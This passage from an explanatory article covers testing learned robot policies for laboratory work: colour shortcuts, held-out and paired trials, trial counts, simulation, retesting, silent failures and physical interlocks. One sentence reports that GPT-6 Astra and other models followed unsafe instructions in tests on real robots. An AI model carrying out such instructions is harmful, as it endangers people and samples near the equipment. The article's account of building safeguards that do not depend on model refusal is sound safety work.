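Partial control may be the best compromise. Goldberg recommends starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay nearly the same, such as sorting parcels, and combining learned models with conventional engineering. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose sorting machines work this way and have handled more than 100 million parcels. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Such drops are a bigger problem in a laboratory than in a warehouse if the dropped object is the only sample.

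### Will more data be enough?

Roboticists disagree about how far learning from data can go, and about whether cameras can supply all the data a robot needs.

The strongest recent evidence that cameras can substitute for touch sensors is Physical Intelligence's success at most of Benjie Holson's household tasks, several of which he chose because he thought they required a sense of force or touch. Holson explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that a camera on the wrist records how far the rubber fingers and the object bend, and the network can infer the force from that. Nautilus quotes him as writing that if vision keeps proving good enough, useful manipulation can be achieved by collecting data, without a new invention.

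Physical Intelligence reports in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robots completed the hardest task in three of the five categories, and that the average success rate was 52%. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new recordings. A comparison model without the earlier robot training completed none of the tasks, which is the company's main argument for large and varied robot datasets.

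Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT also argued for data in a 2025 debate, which Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus said that the assumptions behind physical models fail outside controlled settings. Tedrake described a robot that cored and sliced apples and began to recover from errors as its data grew, though no one had programmed it to. But he also wanted sensors for force and touch, so arguing for data doesn't necessarily mean arguing for vision alone.

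On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling warned that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard argued that real-world robot data are scarce and tasks endlessly varied, so scaling up without underlying structure could produce brittle robots. Frank Park wanted to build in known principles of motion and force. Animesh Garg favoured combining learning from data with physical models because, in his examples, robots that learned only from raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could predict.

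One argument against relying on cameras is that dexterity also depends on touch. Rodney Brooks, a veteran robot builder, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them, and that nobody has done the same for touch. He cites an experiment in which a woman needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it, and about four times as long when her fingertips were numb. Nathan Lepora, who develops touch sensors at the University of Bristol, told Nautilus that vision may reach diminishing returns, and that he had yet to see robots that rely on it use tools properly.

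Some of this evidence is dated. Brooks wrote before Physical Intelligence's results, and he supported his case with Holson's earlier doubts about learning from demonstrations. In August 2026, Li Yuan reported in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* on GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist's previous model, GEN-1, had raised average success on some simple tasks from 64% to 99% after training on more than 500,000 hours of data.

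Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but in 2025 he estimated that a large vision-language model learns from about 100,000 years' worth of text and images, while the largest robot dataset held about one year. Generalist's 500,000 hours come to 57 years. The two datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the gap has apparently shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to under 2,000.

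For a bottle with a new cap, the dispute over touch matters less than it does for scraping or pouring. A better sense of touch might improve the robot's grip, but the robot couldn't use it to tell acid from buffer in identical bottles. Variety in the images matters more, but Holson told Scientific American that the same robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, a task that needed nine hours of recordings would need 90 after one step.

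Laboratories still have to do part of this work themselves, even with the newest general models. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), but those developers still upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application. If every buffer bottle in a laboratory's recordings has a blue cap, fine-tuning can bring back the colour shortcut. Recoloured copies of the recordings, like those in Kim and colleagues' tests, are easy to make but only partly guard against this.

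## What tests would expose the weakness before the robot is used?

A useful test changes the things that are likely to change later, before the robot handles anything valuable. Testing on more photographs of the same bottles would not reveal the weakness. The test takes a few days of bench time and some spare caps, with mostly water as the test liquid.

### Listing what may change

The laboratory should first write down what could differ next month from what the robot saw in training:

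| What may change | Values worth testing |
|---|---|
| Cap colour | The usual colour, white, and a colour that marks another reagent |
| Label | The usual design, another design, a stained label, a label facing away |
| Liquid colour | Clear, and every colour the experiment can produce |
| Fill level | Nearly full, half full, nearly empty |
| Container shape | The usual bottle, a taller one, a wider one |
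| Supplier | A complete bottle from each likely supplier |
| Lighting | Lamps only, lamps and daylight, one lamp off |
| Camera position | The usual mount, and a shift of about a centimetre |
| Clutter | A clear bench, a busy one, and a wrong bottle with the right cap |

The cameras' exposure setting determines whether a lighting test covers the whole robot or only the network. Leaving the cameras on automatic exposure tests the robot as people will use it. To test whether the network itself can cope with darker images, Cowling recommends locking the exposure at its training setting.

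Software can help find difficult container shapes. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a method that looks for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail. When applied to 22 household objects, the method exposed severe failures that standard tests of a general-purpose grasping model had not revealed.

Medicine manufacturers may soon have to write such a list. PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, has drafted *Annex 22*, which covers AI models in critical manufacturing steps. The draft calls for a description of all common and rare variations in a model's input, with pass marks approved before testing starts. The pass marks must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The annex would not bind a research laboratory, but its rules on test data suit any laboratory. It was still a draft when Pharmaceutical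 Online's newsletter *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) came out in mid-November.

### Holding out a colour or a supplier

The usual way to test a perception model is to train it on a random four-fifths of the photographs and score it on the rest. In the two-bottle laboratory, every test photograph would show either a tall bottle with a red label or a squat one with a blue label. The colour-dependent model would classify them all correctly, so no random split of those photographs could reveal that it misclassifies a tall bottle with a blue label.

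Random splits also put near-identical pictures in both the training and test sets. If someone photographs the same bottle ten times in a minute, about eight of the pictures go into training and two into the test. The PIC/S draft therefore says that physical objects in the final test should not have appeared in training, unless their features are independent. For a laboratory, this means buying a few bottles that only the testers use.

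A better split holds out a whole group for testing. In an invented example, a laboratory has 5,000 photographs, 1,000 for each of five cap colours, and its model is right 99% of the time on colours it was trained on but 70% of the time on a new one. A random split gives a score of 99%, because all five colours appear in training. Training on four colours and testing on all 1,000 photographs of the fifth gives 70%.

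The laboratory should repeat this with each colour held out in turn, and look at the lowest of the five scores as well as the average. It can then train the working model on all five colours and use the held-out scores to estimate roughly how well the model would do on a sixth. The estimate is rough because there are only five examples of a new colour, however many photographs there are of each.

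Holding out one supplier's objects works the same way and is closer to what happens when a delivery changes. But it doesn't identify the cause of a failure, because several features may change at once.

Sometimes the data can't be split this way. If every tall bottle has a red label, holding out red labels removes all the tall bottles from the training set, and the model can't learn what one looks like. The laboratory then has to photograph tall bottles with other labels before it can run the test. These photographs are also useful for training, because including some of them makes the model rely less on label color to recognize tall bottles.

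To test a learned policy, the laboratory can leave all the demonstrations with one kind of bottle out of the training data. It then has to score the policy by running the robot with that bottle, because a policy can match recorded movements closely and still drift off course.

### Changing only the colour

If the robot has trouble with a held-out group of new bottles, paired trials show whether cap colour is the cause. The tester puts a bottle on a marked spot and runs the task twice, once with a blue cap and once with a white cap of the same make, keeping the bottle, fill level and lighting the same. A coin toss decides which cap goes first. The tester then repeats the pair at another spot.

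Pairing helps because some positions are harder than others. In Cowling's experiment, the bright and dim runs from the same ball position had the same outcome in 29 of 40 pairs, compared with about 24 expected if position made no difference. The coin toss avoids a problem in his experiment, where he ran all the bright trials on one day and all the dim ones on the next, so he could not separate the effect of the light from the effect of anything else that changed overnight.

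Pairs in which both runs succeed or both fail say nothing about which cap is harder. If colour makes no difference, each of the remaining pairs is equally likely to favour either cap. The probability that all m of them favour the same cap is therefore

2 × (½)^m

If cap colour had no effect, the probability that every pair with differing outcomes would favour the same cap is 0.063 for five such pairs and 0.031 for six. So if the robot fails with the white cap and succeeds with the blue one in six pairs, and the reverse never happens, chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing two separate blocks of ten runs is much less informative. By Cowling's calculation, it would detect a fall in success from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time.

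White should not be the only new colour, because the two-bottle model was confidently wrong only when a label had the other bottle's colour. If red caps normally mark acid, some trials should put a red cap on a buffer bottle. The tester should also put the blue cap on the wrong bottle and remove the right bottle. If the robot then picks up the wrong bottle, it is relying on the cap.

None of these trials needs real reagents. Water can replace most of them, and food dye can supply the colours. Some runs must use undyed water, since a network that has learned to find green water may miss clear water almost completely. Dye can also show which bottle the robot poured from, but only if the bottles are opaque, because in clear bottles it would give the robot an extra cue. For clear bottles, the tester can dissolve a different amount of salt in each one and measure the conductivity of the liquid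 that reaches the beaker.

Water is a poor substitute for liquids that pour differently. Glycerol flows slowly, ethanol spreads and drips, and detergent foams. A dry run can show that the robot chooses the right bottle, but the laboratory still has to check the poured volume with the real liquid or a harmless one that behaves like it.

### Testing changes in combination

A robot that copes with individual changes can still fail when they occur together. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six VLAs in a simulator from 400 fixed starting points. They changed the camera, the lighting, the image quality, the robot's starting pose, the accuracy of its movements and the wording of the instruction, first one at a time and then all at once.

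When all six changes were applied together at the mildest level, a model called VLA-JEPA failed from 13% of the starting points. In 75% of those failures, it had passed all six single-change tests from the same starting point. The reported figures imply that it passed all six from 88% of the starting points overall. The single-change tests were therefore a weak guide to the combined result, because 88% of the combined failures would have come from such starting points if the tests had no predictive value.

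Some robots did the reverse, failing one of the single tests but succeeding with everything changed. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle level, 13.5% of cases got worse in this comparison and 13.75% got better. The average hardly changed, even though more than a quarter of the outcomes did. Some of the reversals in other models may be due to chance, because three of the six models, including VLA-JEPA, choose their movements partly at random.

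Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five cap colours, four liquids, three lighting levels and three positions make 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations. A cheaper aim is pairwise coverage, in which every value of each feature meets every value of each other feature at least once. This takes at least 20 runs, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of cap and liquid and each run can include only one of them. Twenty is also enough, as this plan shows:

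| Cap | Clear liquid | Pink liquid | Blue liquid | Yellow liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Dim, left | Normal, right | Bright, centre | Dim, left |
| White | Normal, centre | Bright, left | Dim, right | Normal, centre |
| Red | Bright, right | Dim, centre | Normal, left | Bright, right |
| Green | Dim, left | Normal, right | Bright, centre | Dim, left |
| Black | Normal, centre | Bright, left | Dim, right | Normal, centre |

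Each cell in the table is one run. Every cap and every liquid appears under all three lighting levels and in all three positions, and the table includes all nine pairs of lighting and position.

The plan tests every pair of values, such as a white cap in dim light, but it may miss a failure that requires three. For example, cap, liquid and lighting have 60 possible combinations, and 20 runs can include only a third of them. The plan may also miss a pair that causes failures only some of the time. If the robot fails in half of its attempts with white caps and pink liquid, a single run has an even chance of missing the problem. Running the whole plan three times reduces that chance to one in eight.

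### How many trials are enough

Twenty successes in twenty trials seem convincing, but they allow a surprisingly high failure rate. If the robot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

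p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, p is 0.139. A robot that ruins about one run in seven therefore still has a 5% chance of passing all twenty trials. Solving for n instead gives the number of faultless trials needed to show that the failure rate is below a chosen limit:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, this is 58.4, so the laboratory needs 59 trials. If it decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs more:

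| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

If each pour and reset takes five minutes, 59 trials take about five hours and 299 take about 25. A test that allows no failures also rejects many good robots. A robot that fails only 1% of the time has a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, so a test that allows one failure may be worth the extra trials it requires.

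The failure-rate limit applies to the mixture of conditions in the test as a whole. Three faultless rounds of the 20-run plan make 60 trials, enough to put the average failure rate below 5%. But each combination of cap and liquid has had only three runs, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% for that combination. The PIC/S draft calls for enough test data in every subgroup to give "adequate statistical confidence", but gives no number. If the laboratory wants the 5% limit to hold for each of its five cap colours, it needs 5 × 59 = 295 faultless trials.

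The laboratory also cannot keep repeating the test until the robot passes. A robot that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 59 trials in a row, but if it takes the whole test ten times, its chance of passing at least once is 39%. After a failure, the laboratory should find the cause, fix it and start the count again. It should also record every attempt.

### Diagnosis, training and retesting

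A failed test also shows which data to collect next. In *VLA-GAUGE* (October 2026), Xiao, Ye and colleagues carried out the full cycle of testing, targeted training and retesting on simulated household tasks.

They first tested 12 VLAs on 270 scenes, with 50 attempts at each. The scenes covered six abilities, including recognising objects, understanding spatial relations and combining several steps. Average success was 32.9% on scenes that kept the layout rules and task structures of LIBERO, the benchmark behind the models' training data, and 7.2% on scenes that departed from them. SimpleVLA-RL, which reportedly succeeds in 99.1% of standard LIBERO trials, averaged 8.0% across the six abilities. π0.5 did best, with 57.0%.

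The researchers next changed one feature at a time, such as lighting, camera position or object size. They tested the two best models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, with 268 settings of these features on 18 of the scenes, and measured how much of its normal success each model kept. On average, the two models kept at least 92% when diffuse light changed and 68% when the target object was 20% larger. The worst change to the robot's starting pose left only 14%. These results fit the earlier finding that lighting does less harm than geometry.

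The researchers then searched for damaging combinations. They selected three, with two, four and eight changes, and ran them on all 270 scenes. The 12 models retained on average 16.5%, 8.5% and 2.9% of their normal performance, respectively. These combinations are close to worst cases, because the search favoured those that greatly reduced the performance of both reference models. A pairwise plan aims instead to test every pair of changes.

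For the training stage, Xiao and colleagues collected the scenes in which all 12 models had failed every time, 27 without added changes and 56 with them. They set aside 6 of the first group and 11 of the second for the retest, and made extra versions of the rest by moving objects, rewording instructions or altering one of the added changes. At 50 successful demonstrations per scene, this produced 16,450 in total. They used these demonstrations to fine-tune two separate versions of π0.5, one for unfamiliar tasks and one for the four-change combination.

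On the held-out scenes, the version for unfamiliar tasks gained 72.4 points and the version for combined changes gained 31.8. Fine-tuning on the LIBERO-Plus dataset, which changes one feature at a time, gained only 10.9 points on the combined changes, although that dataset had more successful demonstrations.

This is good evidence that targeted data help, but it is narrower than the gains suggest. Six and eleven scenes are very few, and fifty attempts at the same scene don't make up for that. The retest for combined changes also used the same mixture as the training: object size, movement errors, image shift and camera height. It shows that π0.5 learned to handle that mixture in new scenes, but it didn't test a different one. The mixture included no change of colour, so the result is little help in predicting how π0.5 would handle white caps.

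A laboratory can copy the cycle on a small scale. If the robot fails with white and green caps, the laboratory can record demonstrations with white caps and keep the green ones for the retest. It should also repeat the trials that the robot passed before, in case the new training has made the robot worse at them. Once the green caps have influenced a decision about training, they no longer count as unseen, and the next round needs another colour.

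### Predicting failures from edited images

Setting up every condition on a real bench is slow, so researchers have tried to predict failures from altered photographs. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, took images from the start of ordinary robot runs and had an image-editing model change them, for example by turning the table blue or adding a person. They passed the edited images to the policy and compared its internal representation of each one with those of normal images. If the distance exceeded a threshold, they counted the image as abnormal. The prediction was simply

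predicted success = 1 − share of edited images that are abnormal

They set the threshold so that the formula gave the right answer in normal conditions. Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time, so the threshold had to mark about 35% of normal images as abnormal.

The researchers checked the predictions in 12 conditions with more than 500 trials on a real arm. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that the first policy would perform only slightly worse with a person near the table and much worse with a table of a different height, where success fell to about 10%. The researchers then recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, and it also rose under other lighting and background colours for which they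 had collected no new data.

The method can miss changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier bottle. It might also miss the most dangerous colour error, which is mistaking a squat bottle with a red label for an ordinary tall one. The two-bottle model represents these bottles almost identically, so a measure based on that representation could class the image as normal and predict success. None of the 12 conditions recoloured the object the robot had to pick up.

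A newer method simulates the whole attempt. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) edited the first image, then used a video model to generate what the cameras would record as the policy moved the robot. People marked each eight-second video as a success or failure, and the team compared these results with more than 1,600 real trials. For the strongest policy, the videos correctly indicated that extra objects on the table hurt performance least, a new background more and an unfamiliar target most. They also showed the policy reaching for a banana, an object familiar from training, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. A bottle with an unfamiliar cap could cause the same kind of mistake, and a video would show it even if the policy's internal representation seemed normal.

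However, the predicted success rates were too low, so a laboratory could use such videos to rank changes but not to certify a robot. The video model also simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

### What simulation can replace

Edited images and simulators are best for deciding what to test on the bench. Sawada and Kasahara's main comparison took 62,400 simulated runs. At five minutes each, the same runs on one real robot would take about seven months nonstop. Simulation is also safer for testing how the robot responds to a dropped acid bottle or a hand in its way.

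Simulators and generated images can't replace the final 59 or 299 trials, which should take place on the real bench with real bottles. Simulators are hard to tune for liquids, a generated image may show light bending incorrectly through glass, and neither includes the automatic adjustments of the laboratory's own camera unless someone has modelled them. The PIC/S draft advises against generated test data and calls for a full justification if they are used.

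### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, cameras and labware. Under the PIC/S draft, any change to the model, the system or the physical objects it works with calls for a decision about retesting, and a decision not to retest needs a full justification. For a laboratory robot, a reasonable minimum would be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New supplier, cap, label or liquid | Paired trials against the old version, then the full count with the new one |
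| New container shape | Runs at every position and fill level |
| Camera moved, replaced or reconnected | A check of settings and images, then runs at every position |
| New lamps or a different room | A check of images, then the pairwise plan |
| Retrained or updated model | Everything |

The last row is strict because two networks trained on the same data can behave differently with unfamiliar colours. If an outside company runs the model, the company may also update it without a request from the laboratory. The laboratory should record the version it tested and turn off automatic updates where it can.

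Camera settings can change unnoticed too. Cowling warns that they can reset when someone reconnects a camera, and he found that a frame-rate option that is normally off was switched on in both of his cameras. He advises against correcting a wrong setting after training, because the correction changes the images. It is safer to restore the settings used for the training recordings, then compare the brightness, saturation and colour balance of new images with those of the training images.

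Medicine manufacturers may face a stricter limit than retesting. The PIC/S draft would bar critical uses of any model that can give different outputs for the same input. That would exclude π0.5, however many trials it passed, because it generates its movements partly at random. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency is reconsidering this position and scheduled a workshop for summer 2026 on which safeguards might make such models acceptable.

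## How do such mistakes spoil an experiment, and which physical checks stop them?

Even a robot that has passed its tests will sometimes pick up the wrong bottle or pour too little. The harm depends largely on whether anyone notices before the laboratory relies on the result.

### Failures that stop the robot and failures that don't

Some failures interrupt the work but do little harm beyond the delay. At the A-Lab, where robots mix, bake and measure powders overnight, a spill, an empty powder supply or a jammed rack halts the run. According to Scientific American, the graduate student who gets the alert can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. But the alert goes out only if something detects the fault, so a robot that pours the wrong liquid without spilling it triggers no alert.

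The same mistake can interrupt the run or go unnoticed, depending on the sensors. In the tests where a standard policy lifted its empty gripper in 82% of trials, a sensor measuring the gripper's width could have stopped the arm each time. Bai and colleagues found that some instruments also failed without returning an error, so their AI agent could not tell success from failure.

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) lists the silent failures of liquid handlers: a partial dose, an air bubble in the pipette tip, or no tip at all. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost machine that many academic laboratories use, has no sensors to detect them, so its log looks the same whether or not the liquid arrived.

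Learned policies can also choose the wrong object and handle it correctly. In a simulated task from *Labference* (2026), a sample sat on a balance and the robot had to add one of four standard weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 g) to reach a target. After training on 180 demonstrations, π0.5 chose the right weight in 20% of 50 episodes and GR00T N1.5 in 18%, which is no better than picking at random. In one episode the balance showed 170 g, the target was 180 g, and π0.5 put the 100 g weight on the pan. A gripper check would have missed the mistake because the grasp, transfer and release all worked, but a check of the balance would have caught it because the reading should then have been 270 g.

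### Three routes to harm

The most direct harm is to the sample. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* that many laboratory steps are irreversible, such as using up a reagent or contaminating a well. If the robot drops the only vial of a patient's tissue, the experiment cannot continue.

Contamination is harder to notice than a dropped vial. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies DNA until there is enough to detect, and a careful run includes a control well that contains everything except the DNA sample. If the robot uses the same pipette tip for a sample and then for the control, DNA can get into the control and invalidate the comparison. A faulty protocol can cause this even without a vision error. Setty and colleagues collected 11 supposedly correct protocols from Opentrons' tutorials and library, and two of them reused a tip when they shouldn't have.

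A wrong bottle can also create a hazard. Bleach and acid give off chlorine when mixed, and acid in a closed vial of carbonate solution can produce enough gas to burst the vial. Bai and colleagues warn that safety limits must not depend on an AI model refusing unsafe instructions, because GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions in tests on real robots. Refusal also wouldn't help when a robot misreads a cap, because the instruction to add buffer is safe and the danger comes from the robot picking up the wrong bottle.

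The least visible harm is to the data. When software chooses the next experiments, a silent failure leads to what Setty and colleagues call "corrupted data that compounds".

### Five repeats that agree

Repeating an experiment may not reveal the mistake, as an invented example shows. A self-driving laboratory compares two reagents, A and B, by how much product each one gives. B has a pale yellow cap, and next to it stands a bottle of water whose supplier has just switched to white caps. The network never trained on white caps, and it gives the water a higher score for "reagent B" than the real bottle. The bottles stay in place and the light is constant, so the camera records nearly the same picture every time and the network makes the same mistake in all five repeats:

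| Reagent in the record | Liquid the robot added | Yield in five repeats (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 55.1, 54.6, 55.3, 54.8, 55.2 | 55.0 |
| B | Water | 41.8, 42.3, 42.0, 41.7, 42.2 | 42.0 |

The real yield with B is 71%. The five recorded values agree so closely that their 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 42.3%, and the difference between A and what was recorded as B would be highly significant in a statistical test.

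The average of n repeats is

true value + b + average noise

where b is any error common to all the repeats. The noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but b stays the same however many repeats there are. Here b is −29 percentage points and the noise in the average is about 0.1.

The software discards B and uses its next 40 experiments to find the best temperature and concentration for A. The results are all correct, but none of them involves B, so nothing in the new data contradicts the decision.

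An erratic network would have done less damage. If it had misread the bottle in only two of the five repeats, the yields would have been roughly 42, 71, 71, 42 and 71%, and the standard deviation of 16 points would probably have led someone to investigate. B would still have beaten A, with an average of 59%. Doing some repeats differently can therefore expose a consistent mistake. If a technician had added B by hand in one of the five, a result of 71% would have stood out from four results of 42%.

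### A fault found a week later

At the drug-discovery company Recursion, one failure went unnoticed for a week. It involved a machine that uses sound to move tiny volumes of liquid into a plate of wells. Recursion's *Improving Wet Lab Automation with Computer Vision* explains that if the robotic grippers catch the plate too early, it ends up slightly out of line and the liquid misses the wells. The machine didn't detect the error, so scientists learned of it only when they collected the data and found that 20 to 30% of the wells were unusable.

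The cause was mechanical, but a learned policy that put a plate down a millimetre off would have the same effect. Recursion estimated that misalignment happened about 5% of the time and ruined a third of the data from a plate of 1,500 experiments. That comes to 500 lost experiments on an affected plate, or about 25 per plate on average. The loss is modest if someone notices it, but otherwise the software may record that hundreds of compounds had no effect on cells that never received them.

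Recursion used a camera and an algorithm to detect the misalignment, so that the machine could turn the plate over again and correct it. The same team trained an algorithm to notice missing vial caps. They started with white caps and then had to add other colours, and the engineer Matthew Viglione noted that technicians' pen marks on the vials could also cause errors. A visual check like this can fail on objects it was not trained on, just as the robot can.

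### When the camera decides the next step

In some laboratories, a vision system's reading directly controls the chemistry. *Closed-Loop* (2025) presents HeinSight 4.0, which finds the vessel in the image, separates solid, liquid and air, and measures colour and cloudiness. It uses changes between frames to infer, for example, that a solid has dissolved. The equipment then stirs, heats or makes another adjustment according to a set of rules. Its developers used HeinSight 4.0 for solubility screening and for a drug-formulation process, and installed it at two institutions with different robots.

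Chemists judge by eye whether a solid has dissolved. When a robot acts on a camera system's reading instead, a misreading changes the experiment as well as the record. Suppose the robot tests solubility by putting 100 mg of a solid in a vial and adding solvent 1 mL at a time until the camera system reports a clear liquid. If the solid dissolves at 4 mL, its solubility is about 25 mg/mL. But the system might miss a thin layer of pale solid at the bottom and stop the test at 3 mL, which gives about 33 mg/mL. Or it might mistake scratched glass for cloudiness and continue to 8 mL, which gives 12.5 mg/mL.

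Stopping too early is easier to detect and correct than stopping too late. Someone can evaporate 1 mL of the liquid and weigh what remains, which would be 25 mg instead of the reported 33 mg, and then add more solvent. If the robot stops too late, at 8 mL, the same check leaves the reported 12.5 mg because everything has dissolved, so it doesn't show that the liquid could have held twice as much. To correct this mistake, the laboratory has to start again with new material, which it may not have.

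An independent measurement requires some of the work that the camera saves. Acceleration Consortium's *expert lab assistant for solubility determination* describes an earlier HeinSight system that relied only on webcam images and did not use high-performance liquid chromatography, which can measure how much of a substance is in solution but needs calibration for each compound. A laboratory could compromise by using chromatography on, say, one vial in ten and on any vial whose result would change which compound it pursues.

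### Checks that don't share the network's mistakes

A check is most useful when it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the network. The rate of undetected wrong bottles is

P(wrong bottle) × P(check passes it, given a wrong bottle)

In an invented example, a network picks the wrong bottle once in 200 pours. A barcode scanner that misses one wrong bottle in 1,000 would reduce undetected errors to one in 200,000 pours. A second network trained on the same photographs might accept nine out of ten of the first network's mistakes, which would leave one undetected error in about 220 pours. Learned step checkers, including models of the kind that *LabRobFail* tests, can have this problem if their training images lack the same colours as those of the network they check.

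Physical checks have gaps too, but in different places:

| Fault | Barcode | Scale under the intended bottle | Scale under the receiving vessel | Pressure sensor in the pipette | Control sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bottle | Detects it | Detects it | Only if the density differs | Only if the liquid flows differently | Only if the control exposes the swap |
| Right label, wrong contents | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the density differs | Only if the liquid flows differently | Often detects it |
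| Short dose | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it | Usually detects it | Only if the result changes enough |
| Liquid lands outside the vessel | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, unless the liquid lands on the scale | Misses it | Often detects it |
| Contaminated tip | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Often detects it |

**Barcodes.** The robot should show the bottle to a fixed scanner after picking it up and before opening or pouring from it. Scanning the bottle on the shelf is less reliable, because the arm may then pick up the one next to it. If the scanner can't read a code, the robot should put the bottle back. Some commercial systems already include barcode scanners, such as Ginkgo Bioworks' modular laboratory carts, according to Scientific American. Like a printed marker, a barcode identifies only the label, so a scan can't detect the wrong contents in a correctly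 labelled bottle.

**Weighing.** Weighing only the receiving vessel would have missed the swapped reagent, since 10 g of water weighs the same as 10 g of B. A scale under B's place on the shelf would have caught it, because that bottle should have lost 10 g but lost nothing. Weighing works less well for very small doses, because a microlitre of water weighs a milligram and evaporation can cause an error of that size. Weighing also wouldn't have helped with Recursion's plates, because liquid that lands between the wells is still on the plate. A sensor that confirms the plate's position before dispensing would be more useful there.

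**Pressure and flow.** Setty and colleagues describe how Hamilton liquid handlers record the pressure in each pipette over time and compare it with the normal curve for that type of liquid. A bubble or a blocked tip changes the curve. Machines with this monitoring cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000. Setty and colleagues added a webcam and a learned monitor to the OT-2, but in a live test the monitor, at its default setting, missed all five doses of water that were too small.

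Sensors on the tubing can work with clear liquids. Bai and colleagues worked with a chemistry platform whose optical sensors detect the boundary between liquid and gas. When the pump was supposed to draw 650 microlitres of acetonitrile, a colourless solvent, the sensors measured between 638 and 642, a shortfall of 1 to 2%. Such a sensor would measure how much liquid had passed but would not identify it.

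**Force.** A force sensor can stop the arm before it breaks a vial or damages an instrument. Bai and colleagues simulated a gripper finger pressing on an obstruction at 1 mm per second, with the force rising by 20 newtons for each millimetre. The software requested a stop when the force had changed by 3 newtons, which took 0.15 seconds, and the arm took another 0.2 seconds to halt. The force therefore reached

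0.35 s × 1 mm/s × 20 N/mm = 7 N

compared with about 20 N after a full second without the stop. Speed matters a great deal. At 10 mm per second, with the software checking every 0.05 seconds as in their simulation, the same calculation gives about 50 N, which could be too late for thin glass. A force sensor also can't distinguish two bottles of the same weight.

**Controls.** In the example with reagents A and B, a deliberate run with water would have given 42%, the same as "B". That wouldn't prove that the robot had poured water, since B might not work, but it would be a good reason to look at the bottle before discarding the reagent.

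Controls should be spread across the plate, because failures in one corner could easily miss controls that were all in a single column. If a quarter of the wells failed at random, the chance that 16 controls would all escape is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. Controls can't save the sample, because their results arrive at the same time as the results from the other wells. The robot can also spoil the controls themselves. If it puts the drug being tested into an untreated control well, for instance, the drug will look less effective than it is.

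### Stopping before the irreversible step

It is best to catch a wrong bottle while the robot is still holding it. The laboratory should mark the steps in each procedure that it can't undo, such as pouring, piercing a seal, heating, adding a compound to cells and throwing something away. Each of these steps should have an interlock, a control that blocks the command until the independent checks have passed. The interlock has to be separate from the network that chose the action.

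An alarm after a fault often comes too late. Setty and colleagues' system could pause the OT-2 only between steps of the protocol, about 13 seconds after the fault. Stopping instantly can also be dangerous, for example if it cuts the stirring or cooling of a hot reaction. The laboratory therefore has to decide in advance how to stop each step safely. During a pour, the robot might hold the bottle upright and turn the heater off, but leave the stirrer on.

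To prevent hazardous mixtures, the interlock needs a list of permitted combinations, limited to those in approved recipes, so that the robot can't make any others by accident. A list of dangerous combinations is less reliable because someone has to identify every bad pair, and 20 liquids make 190 pairs. The list of permitted combinations should also set a maximum volume and cover the waste container, where acid discarded in the morning may mix with bleach discarded in the afternoon.

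Such a list works only if the system identifies each liquid by some means other than the camera. If the perception model has labelled the acid as buffer, the interlock will check "buffer plus bleach" and allow it. Even with barcodes, the list can't protect against a bottle filled with the wrong liquid. The safest measure is to keep bleach out of reach of a robot that handles acid, and to work with small amounts in a fume hood.

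*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes similar limits in software for an AI-run chemistry robot. The system won't start chemistry until a technician has completed the setup, and it rejects recipes that define the limiting reagent inconsistently. It can restart after some faults, but not after one that would recur, such as an impossible recipe. It also limits the number of automatic restarts, and rebooting the server doesn't reset the count. If the program crashes during a campaign, the robot goes into an error state instead of resuming from a record that may no longer match the bench. These rules confirm that someone completed the setup, but they don't check that every vial is in the right place.

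### Conditions attached to a skill

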